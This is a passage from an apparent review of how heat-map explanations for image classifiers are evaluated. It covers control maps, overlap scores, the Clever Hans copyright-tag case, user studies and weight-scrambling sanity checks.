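The scores can still be useful for measuring how well a map locates an object. If the goal were to locate minarets, the corner map's score of zero would be appropriate, and so would the rectangle's high score, at least on a collection where the minaret is always in the middle.

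### Control maps on real photographs

Because of this problem, Zhang and colleagues included a control that always points at the centre of the picture. On the PASCAL test pictures, the control was right 69.5% of the time. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides the class score among the pixels by passing it back layer by layer, scored 68.1% with one of the networks. On COCO, a collection of more crowded scenes, the control was right 27.7% of the time and LRP scored 32.5%.

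They call the game "trivial for images with large dominant objects" and also report results on a difficult subset, in which the target category covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. On PASCAL, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on the full set but 42.6% on the difficult subset, where the contrastive method with GoogleNet scored 72.3%. A good method can therefore do far better than the centre on pictures like these. Caltech-101 would supply few of them, because its objects are large and centred.

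In one of Zhang and colleagues' failure cases, the map for "sink" pointed at the tap. They explain that the two often occur together. The game counts this as a miss, but if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map correctly showed how it did so.

Control maps can still outscore explanation methods on recent tests. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector that classifies photographs in an online shop's reviews as real or AI-generated. They tested heat maps on 200 real photographs in which an image generator had inserted or repainted something, each with a mask of the region the generator was meant to change. They compared 15 explanation methods with three controls: random values, a bright blob in the centre and an edge filter.

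Kuturin and colleagues scored the maps with the pointing game, relevance mass accuracy and pixel average precision. Pixel average precision ranks all the pixels by their brightness in the heat map and is high if the pixels in the mask come first. They also ran a causal test, in which they blurred regions in the order given by each map and measured how much further the detector's score fell than with a random map. The table gives the results for the controls, occlusion, and their own "region ensemble", which combines three maps based on superpixels or image patches.

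| Map | Pointing game | Pixel average precision | Mass accuracy | Extra fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge control | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.015 |
| Centre control | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.037 |
| Random control | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0.168 | (baseline) |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.176 |
| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.155 |

A different method came first on each of the three measures. The edge filter won the pointing game. RISE scored 0.800, but Kuturin and colleagues don't rank it because only five of its maps contained any positive importance. The region ensemble came first on pixel average precision, but its lead over the centre control was 0.004 and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Occlusion came first on mass accuracy.

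The order of the methods is different again in the last column. Occlusion and the region ensemble clearly beat the random map, while the confidence intervals for the edge and centre controls include zero. Judged by pixel average precision alone, occlusion would have ranked far below a blob in the middle of the frame. Another method passed the causal test even though its average precision, 0.138, was lower than the random map's.

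The centre control also did better on larger edits. On the 58 pictures with small edits, its average precision was 0.290, compared with 0.336 for the region ensemble. On the eight with the largest edits, it was 0.925, compared with 0.743 for the ensemble. Eight pictures are very few, but the direction of the change makes sense because a very large region almost has to include the centre.

Both kinds of score warrant caution here. The detector flagged only 75 of the 200 pictures as fake. It missed the edit in the other 125, so there was little reason to expect even a faithful map to highlight it. The masks were also imprecise. For one generator, about a third of the changed area typically lay outside the region it was asked to change.

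The causal test used only blur, which may have favoured occlusion, since occlusion also works by blurring in this study. On an earlier version of the detector, replacing regions with the average colour instead reversed the sign of the superpixel maps' advantage. The causal column is better evidence about the detector than the overlap columns, but it covers only one way of damaging the picture.

Kuturin and colleagues accept a heat map only if it beats the best control and the confidence interval for the margin lies above zero. They call this a necessary condition and don't claim to have found a faithful explanation.

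### The horse and the copyright tag

Controls deal with maps that score well without using the network. A correct map can also get a low score, and there is a well-known real case of this. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on the PASCAL 2007 images. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image features. Both classified horses accurately.

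They explained both classifiers with LRP. For the same photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and other pictures rarely did. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and that neither the PASCAL competition's organisers nor its participants had noticed the tags for many years.

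Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the map by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Both heat maps gave useful information about their classifiers, but the network's map would score well on all three overlap measures and the Fisher vector map would score badly. Someone who used overlap to choose an explanation method might therefore have rejected LRP as a way to explain the Fisher vector classifier, and missed the evidence that the classifier relied on the caption.

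The tag has since misled a different kind of model. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a network to treat horses as anomalies among ImageNet pictures. The heat maps were expected to highlight the horses, but some highlighted the watermark and others highlighted bars, grids and fences.

The neural network in the 2019 comparison also used a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the software padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the heat maps for all 20 categories. They later found it with a program that groups a category's heat maps by similarity, so that unusual strategies show up as separate clusters.

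The same program sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. One group centred on horses and riders, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. An average overlap score would have merged the groups into one number. It could have shown that the maps often highlighted areas outside the horse, but not that a fixed piece of text was responsible.

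The editing makes this case convincing, because a bright corner alone could also have been a fault in LRP. A heat map that highlights a region outside the object gives the tester a hypothesis about the classifier, which the tester can check by changing that region and running the classifier again. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' test, the tag had the same effect on a picture of a car, which rules out the possibility that the classifier was responding to something else near the tag.

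### More overlap after training: the brain MRI study

Researchers sometimes train a network to produce better-looking heat maps, then report a rise in overlap. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether faithfulness scores also rise. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice shows one of three kinds of brain tumour, outlined by radiologists.

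Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and again with an extra term in the training objective, called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. This term rewards the network when flipping or cropping the picture changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The term doesn't use the tumour outlines, and they point out that a network could satisfy it by highlighting the same shortcut every time.

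They measured faithfulness with insertion, deletion and IROF, which divides the picture into superpixels and removes them in order of their average importance. The table gives averages over five divisions of the patients into training and test groups.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra term | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
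| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Both overlap scores rose for every kind of tumour. Overall, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. For meningiomas, however, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 and insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

This supports the paper's title, but it doesn't show that the explanations failed to become more faithful. Insertion and deletion both changed by 0.05, and the standard deviations across the five groups were 0.06 to 0.07, so a modest improvement or decline could easily go unnoticed. Akter and colleagues therefore treat the figures as descriptive. They used one dataset, one network architecture, one explanation method and one random seed, so another training run might give a different pattern.

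The two columns are also hard to compare because both use Grad-CAM, but the extra term changed the network. Overlap would rise if the new network relied more on the tumour and the maps faithfully reflected this, which would be an improvement in the network. It would also rise if the network still used the same evidence and only its Grad-CAM maps had moved towards the tumour, which would make the maps more misleading.

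The second possibility is hard to dismiss for this dataset because earlier work had shown that tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including anatomical cues and how the slices were selected. For pituitary tumours, the network was right more than 94% of the time under both kinds of training, but the pointing game score was only 7.13% with ordinary training and 12.67% with the extra term. The network may recognise these slices by the surrounding anatomy, or Grad-CAM may be highlighting the wrong place. Akter and colleagues don't claim to know which, and the overlap scores can't distinguish between the two.

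### From overlap to faithfulness

Many researchers do treat overlap as evidence of faithfulness. In their 2025 survey, Wan and colleagues list the pointing game, IoU and relevance mass accuracy among the measures of fidelity, their term for faithfulness. They put these in the same column as deletion and insertion. (For their own comparison of 12 methods on bird photographs, however, they measured fidelity with a deletion score.)

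Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) make a more specific version of the argument in *CHiQPM*. Their classifier, also called CHiQPM, describes each category by a few shared features, such as a red eye. On average, 83.4% of the brightness in its Grad-CAM maps for the CUB bird photographs fell on the bird, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They read this as "improved faithfulness".

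Norrenbrock and colleagues' reason is that the bird "can be considered the region of the image responsible for the classification". This is a sensible starting point, because the category labels refer to the bird and people tell species apart by looking at it. A classifier with high accuracy on varied photographs probably uses the bird a good deal, so a heat map that highlighted none of the bird would be suspicious. They also don't expect 100%, because a network that recognises a bird's shape may respond on both sides of its outline.

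But the argument needs this to be true of the two networks, and the overlap scores don't test it. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose there were a correct importance map for each network, scaled so that its values add up to 1, and that a share $q$ of it lay on the bird. If a heat map has a mass accuracy of $m$, then at least

$$|m - q|$$

of its brightness must be in the wrong place, since that much would have to cross the outline to make the shares equal.

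If both networks use only the bird, $q = 1$, and at least 24.2% of the brightness is misplaced for the ResNet-50 and at least 16.6% for CHiQPM, which favours CHiQPM. If both networks take a quarter of their evidence from the branches and sky, $q = 0.75$. The minimum is then 0.8% for the ResNet-50 and 8.4% for CHiQPM, so the same two scores favour the ResNet-50. If CHiQPM relies more on the bird, with $q = 0.834$ compared with $0.758$ for the ResNet-50, both maps could have placed all their brightness correctly. The higher overlap would then come from a difference between the networks, and the explanations could be equally faithful.

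So to infer faithfulness from overlap, we have to assume that each network's output depends only on the object. Even then the inference is incomplete, because these figures are only minimums. A map that highlights a bird's tail has perfect mass accuracy, but it is still wrong if the network's output depended on the eye. To conclude that the map with more overlap is more faithful, we also have to assume that the two maps are about equally accurate within the outline.

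To check the first assumption, a tester can keep the bird, replace the background with one from another photograph and see whether the class score changes. If the score stays the same over many backgrounds, a map that is bright on the background is probably wrong, and a low overlap score counts against the explanation. If the score changes, as it did when Lapuschkin and colleagues moved the copyright tag, a faithful map should include some of the background. This test would be particularly important on Caltech-101, where the backgrounds vary with the category.

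## Studies with people

Overlap scores and perturbation tests don't require anyone to look at a heat map. But heat maps are meant for people to use, so other researchers show explanations to participants and record their responses. Some ask which explanation participants prefer or trust. Others test whether an explanation helps participants predict the classifier's output or make better decisions. None of the studies below used Caltech-101, but they tested several of the same methods, including LIME, SHAP, occlusion and Grad-CAM.

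### Which explanation people prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed people an input, the network's label for it and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 answers from 455 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They ran separate studies for images, text, audio and heart recordings, and took the images from CIFAR-10.

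Five of the six image methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), mark parts of the picture. The sixth, explanation by example, instead shows the training pictures that produce the most similar activity in the network's last convolutional layer.

Participants chose the examples in 89.6% of the comparisons that included them. Grad-CAM++ won 50.8% of its comparisons, LIME 47.7% and SHAP 33.7%. The six methods' rates average 50%, so the examples' high rate lowered the others. If every map lost to the examples equally often, Grad-CAM++ won about 61% of its comparisons with other maps. For text, LIME won 70.4% of its comparisons and the examples 43.7%.

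Jeyakumar and colleagues point out a drawback of judging maps by viewers' votes. If a network recognises an aeroplane by the sky around it, a map that correctly highlights the sky loses votes because viewers would rather see the aeroplane marked. A map highlighting the blue padding that Lapuschkin and colleagues found around aeroplane pictures could lose votes for the same reason.

Explanations by example avoid the problem because they don't mark any part of the image. A row of ship images next to a picture of a ship looks like a good reason for the classification whether the network used the hull or the water. Such examples would probably look especially convincing on Caltech-101, where objects appear in stereotyped poses. Jeyakumar and colleagues conclude only that these explanations appeal most to people without knowledge of machine learning, not that they are better.

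A person can also stand in for the classifier in an insertion test. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) did this in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*. They showed participants an almost black picture and uncovered a little more every four seconds, most important regions first, until the participant named the object or a minute had passed. They used 102 pictures from 17 categories and compared occlusion, LRP and ProtoPNet, a network that matches parts of a picture to parts of its training pictures. As a standard, they used maps from an online game in which players had marked the most informative parts of each picture.

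People recognised objects about as well from regions chosen by the explanation methods as from regions chosen by the players, although the regions often differed a lot. Being recognisable to people is a form of plausibility. For the wolf-and-husky classifier, a faithful map would uncover the snow first, so the participant would have to wait to see the animal.

### Predicting the classifier's output

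Someone who understands how a classifier works should be able to predict its output for a new picture. Researchers call this simulatability. When they test it, a person's prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's output, even if the classifier is wrong about the picture.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested 64 people with a technical background. Their network detected 20 kinds of object in PASCAL pictures. Participants had to predict whether it would report a cat in seven test pictures and a horse in seven others. To help them, each test picture came with 12 similar training pictures and the network's results for those: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw LRP heat maps for the 12 training pictures, but nobody saw one for the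 test picture. (Alqaraawi and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the network's numerical scores, which made no significant difference.)

Participants with heat maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% without them (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 pictures. Seeing heat maps accounted for about 6% of the variation in participants' scores and made no difference to their confidence.

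Both groups did worse than a simple rule. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, six times correctly and four times wrongly, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants seem to have trusted the network too much. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, when it was right on only 42.9% of the pictures. They correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error, apparently for the group with heat maps.)

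The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. With heat maps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% without. They also mentioned the background and colour less often when they had the maps. This could be harmful, because contrast or lighting may affect the output but a map can't highlight them, just as LIME couldn't mark the sepia in the "retro" photographs.

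In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study, with 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk. About 240 passed the attention checks for each of three datasets. Each participant studied five pictures, each shown with the network's label and, depending on the group, one kind of explanation. The participant then predicted the network's label for seven new pictures, and repeated the exercise twice with other pictures. One group saw no explanations, and another saw control maps from a program that marks eye-catching areas without using the classifier.

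Participants saw no explanations for the seven new pictures. If an explanation method simply encoded the network's label, participants who saw its output during the test could predict every label without learning anything about the network. For the two datasets with animals, Colin and colleagues also chose pictures so that the network was right on half of them. A participant who just named the animal would therefore score 50%.

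They measure the benefit of an explanation method by a ratio,

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's label for picture $x$ and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a participant who has studied $K$ pictures with explanations. The bottom line is the accuracy of participants who studied the same pictures without explanations. A ratio of 1 therefore means that the explanations didn't help. The table combines the ratios after 5, 10 and 15 pictures, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

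| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Participants predicted how a network would label images of huskies and wolves from a dataset like the one Ribeiro and colleagues used. The network relied on the background. Participants without explanations predicted 61.6% of its labels correctly on average, and those with Grad-CAM predicted 82.5%. Explanations helped less with images of leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape.

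None of the explanation methods helped people predict when a ResNet-50 would label an ImageNet image "kit fox" and when "red fox". But Colin and colleagues chose this pair because the network often confuses the two, so the result may not hold for the rest of ImageNet.

The best method also depended on the dataset. The plain gradient was one of the two least useful methods for huskies and wolves, but tied for most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the cue explains this. Snow covers a large area, which the plain gradient breaks into scattered specks. The veins and edges of a leaf are fine details, which Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't resolve.

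They explain the fox result differently. A heat map shows which regions of an image matter to the network but not which features of those regions do, so a highlighted ear could matter for its width or its pointedness. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories look. The similarity was generally higher for the foxes, which supports the explanation. But it can't be complete, because Integrated Gradients had a higher similarity score on the leaves (0.411) than any method had on the foxes, and it still helped.

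### Deciding whether to accept a label

A user usually has to decide whether to accept the network's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 lay people. About half judged pictures from ImageNet, and the rest judged pictures from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. All participants saw the picture, a ResNet-34's label and its confidence, and had to say whether the label was right.

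One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for the small region that gives the class the highest score), a control map, or three similar training pictures. The control map came from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

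| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Control map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the similar pictures helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the control map did, and Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation and the control map didn't differ significantly from each other. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with the similar pictures or extremal perturbation than with no explanation. Most people don't know enough about breeds to notice that a similar-looking dog is the wrong breed.

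The network had misclassified an unusually large share of these pictures. A third were ordinary pictures that it got wrong, and another third were adversarial. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is more often than any group was right on the dog pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated the results for ordinary pictures in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time and the best group with a map was right 88.8% of the time, so maps helped by up to four percentage points. A fixed confidence threshold, with no person involved, was right 80.8% of the time. People with any of the three kinds of map, including the control, did better than the threshold by roughly 6 to 8 points, so much of the benefit must come from something other than information about the network,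 perhaps from drawing attention to the object. People with the control map were also more inclined to reject labels.

For ordinary dog pictures, the threshold scored 81.1%, and people shown any of the maps scored lower. People shown similar training pictures scored slightly higher than the threshold, at 82.9%. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps.

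### Trust in wrong predictions

An explanation can lead people to a wrong decision by making a bad prediction look convincing. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) examined this in *HIVE*, using bird photographs from CUB and pictures from ImageNet in 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to explain. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. They hid the category names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

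In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table gives the percentage of predictions they believed.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0 | 62.8 |
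| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0 | 64.4 |

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, since people mostly believed the network even when it was wrong. The table doesn't show that the explanations caused the belief, because no group judged the predictions without them. Kim and colleagues left that group out because, with the names hidden, its participants would have had no basis for judging. The gap between the columns is better evidence about the explanations. For Grad-CAM on birds it is only five percentage points, so the maps did little to help people tell good predictions from bad ones.

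In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and tried to choose the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. So the maps helped people mainly when the network's own prediction was correct.

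Participants still liked having explanations. They wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### Three methods on three kinds of measure

These studies used different people, networks and pictures, so the apparent gap between preference and performance could come from differences between the studies. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured preference and performance in the same participants and computed seven automatic scores for the same maps. They compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, and originally predicted that people would prefer guided backpropagation and perform best with it.

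The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and the analysis covers 166 of them. Each participant saw heat maps from only one explanation method. In each of 12 trials, they saw three ImageNet pictures of one category, with heat maps explaining a ResNet-50. They estimated the percentage of pictures in that category that the network classifies correctly, then predicted which of six further pictures it would get right. At the end, they filled in questionnaires on satisfaction and trust, with answers from 1 to 5.

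| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 | Higher |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 | Higher |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 | Higher |
| Error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 | Lower |
| Wrong predictions for single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% | Lower |
| Insertion | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 | Higher |
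| Deletion | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 | Lower |
| Monotonicity | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 | Higher |
| Sparseness | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 | Lower |
| Entropy | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 | Lower |
| Sensitivity | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 | Lower |
| Brightness inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 | Higher |

Monotonicity is the correlation between the map's values and the class probability as the tester inserts pixels. Sparseness and entropy are meant to measure how concise a map is, and sensitivity is how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly.

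The questionnaires showed no significant differences. The confidence intervals for satisfaction rule out a gap of more than about a third of a point between Grad-CAM and either of the others. A further questionnaire on whether the classifier seemed trustworthy gave the same result.

People performed slightly differently depending on the explanation method. Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly more closely than users of the other two methods, by 2.2 and 3.2 percentage points. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users, but the difference between them and guided backpropagation users was not significant.

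Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automatic scores. Kares and colleagues suggest that it may suit audits where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The case for it is weak because the method ranked first on deletion but last on insertion, and it did no better than random pixels in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

Grad-CAM's advantage with people may also come partly from how the maps were displayed. Participants saw Grad-CAM's colours over the photograph, LIME's regions over a faint copy of it, and guided backpropagation's edges without a photograph behind them. The original photograph appeared above every map, but only Grad-CAM let participants see clearly what was under the bright areas without comparing two images.

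A more basic problem is that no group worked without heat maps, so the study can't show that any of the three methods helped. A ResNet-50 classifies about 77% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so if the test pictures were typical, someone who always predicted success would have been wrong about 23% of the time. The error rates in the study were higher than that, at 37% to 40%, though still better than tossing a coin.

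### Automatic scores and human results

If an automatic score predicted how much a map helps people, researchers could skip most of these studies. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three overlap measures predict this: IoU, the pointing game, and whether a box around the map matches the object's box. For 150 correctly classified pictures from each dataset, they correlated the picture's overlap with the share of people who judged its label correctly.

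For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between IoU and human accuracy were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. Even at 0.22, IoU accounts for only about 5% of the variation in human accuracy. All the other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Noise probably weakened the correlations somewhat. Judging by the numbers of participants and pictures, only about two people saw each picture with a given explanation, so a picture's human accuracy was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between overlap and people's confidence in a prediction.

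Colin and colleagues looked at faithfulness scores instead, and compared whole methods rather than single pictures. Deletion scores correlated only weakly with their utility measure, and if anything negatively. The methods that helped least with the wolves and leaves were among the best on deletion. Insertion and μ-Fidelity predicted utility no better. μ-Fidelity measures how well the total importance of a random set of pixels matches the drop in the classifier's score from replacing those pixels. These correlations are rough estimates because they come from six methods on three datasets, one of which showed no benefit.

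Kares and colleagues tested each of their seven scores separately for each of three explanation methods, checking whether people made smaller errors in estimating the network's accuracy on categories whose maps scored better. Of the 21 tests, 12 were significant, but only five of those were in the expected direction. Overlap, the share of a map's brightness inside the object's box, did relatively well. An extra 10 percentage points of overlap went with an error 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for guided backpropagation. Better deletion scores also went with smaller errors for guided backpropagation and LIME.

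Two of the seven surprising results may have a simple cause. Concise maps should score well on both sparseness and entropy, but the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders. This would make sense if the sparseness score rises as a map becomes more concise, as its name implies. Those two results would then be in the expected direction.

The significance tests also look stronger than they are. There were only 12 categories, so each score took only 12 values per method, however many people took part. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between categories. If the network's accuracy was hard to guess for two or three categories, any score that happened to be unusual for those categories would appear related to people's errors.

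Together, these results are a good reason not to substitute the automatic scores for user studies, but a much weaker reason to reject deletion or insertion as measures of faithfulness. An accurate measure of faithfulness could still fail to predict human performance, which also depends on whether people can read the map and how hard the task is.

### Useful maps and faithful maps

A heat map can be faithful to a network and still not help people, as with BagNet. The network computes a heat map for each category, adds up its values and chooses the category with the highest total, so the map is part of the calculation. Kim and colleagues showed people the maps for four categories and asked which category BagNet had chosen, which only required finding the map with the most red. On bird pictures, people succeeded 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared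 with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the four maps looked too similar to people. A bad result in a user study is therefore not evidence that a map misrepresents the network.

What a good result shows depends on what the participants did. If they chose the map they liked, they may have chosen it because it marked the object. If they judged whether a label was right, they could use the map to find the object and then rely on their own knowledge, as people given Nguyen and colleagues' control map presumably did.

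Asking people to predict the network's output on new pictures comes closest to a test of faithfulness. Answers are scored against that output, so a participant who names the right animal gets no credit if the network's output was a different one. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human labels out of such tests. If the new pictures come without maps, people can only do better if they learned something about the network from the maps they saw before.

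But people can also learn to predict a network's labels from an unfaithful map. If a method highlighted the bottom strip of every photograph, whatever the network does, people studying the wolf classifier would look at the ground, notice the snow and predict the labels well. Colin and colleagues' control map, which marks eye-catching areas, shows that a map doesn't help merely by keeping people interested, but it wouldn't reveal that the strip covered the snow by chance. Testing the same method on a second network that uses the animal would reveal this, because the strip should be useless there.

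Prediction is also a coarse test of heat maps, because a participant gives only one label per picture while a map gives a value to every region. Once people understand that the classifier labels pictures with snow as "wolf", they will predict its labels equally well whether the maps put 60% or 95% of their brightness on the snow, and regardless of how the maps rank the other regions.

The choice of test pictures matters too. If every picture with snow also shows a wolf, someone who thinks the network recognises wolves and someone who thinks it recognises snow will make the same predictions. The minaret pictures in Caltech-101 have this problem because of their filled corners. A participant could predict an accurate network's answer just by recognising the minaret, so a map that correctly highlighted the corner would not help unless the study also used pictures that separate the two cues.

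## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Nobody has the correct heat map for an ordinary trained network, but researchers can set up cases in which they know part of it in advance. They can scramble a network's weights and check that the map changes. They can build a network in which some pixels cannot affect the output, so any importance the map gives those pixels is an error. They can also plant a cue in the training pictures and check that the network has learned to use it.

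### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block, from the output to the input in 17 steps. After each step they explained the same picture again and compared the new heat map with the original. They also randomized a single layer while leaving the rest intact.

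The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. This is a serious problem for guided backpropagation, despite its good automatic scores in Kares and colleagues' comparison.

Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been scrambled, but the signs of the importance values no longer matched. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three pixels have a brightness of 0, 0.2 and 1, and the trained network's gradients for them are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.6. After scrambling, the gradients are −0.7, 0.5 and −0.4. Gradient-times-input then gives

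$$\text{trained: } (0,\ -0.08,\ 0.6) \qquad \text{scrambled: } (0,\ 0.1,\ -0.4).$$

If the display shows only the size of each value, both maps rank the brightest pixel first and the black pixel last, even though the brightest pixel counts for the class in one map and against it in the other. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient-times-input and LRP so that much of this structure disappears when the weights are random.

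In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, using MNIST digits and small pictures of clothing. A network can still reach more than 95% accuracy on such a training set by memorising it, but it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so its map would have looked reasonable even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

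The maps that barely changed look much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues trace this to convolution itself, using a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$ whose output is the sum of all its positive responses. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter responds and 0 elsewhere. In an area of uniform colour, the filter responds either everywhere or nowhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of responses changes, and the edge shows up on the map even if the filter's weights are random.

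### Objections to the scrambling test

A map can also stay the same because of the pictures. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on a black background, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and a faithful map would highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this point in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suggest that ImageNet's centred single objects may have a similar effect. If so, Caltech-101 would be an especially poor dataset for the test.

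To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the complete ones. The guided backpropagation maps for this network clearly differed from those for a random network, even on complete digits. Yona and Greenfeld judged this difference from examples, but it is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the network. The result is less useful for explaining an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because the map would still look much the same if the weights were random.

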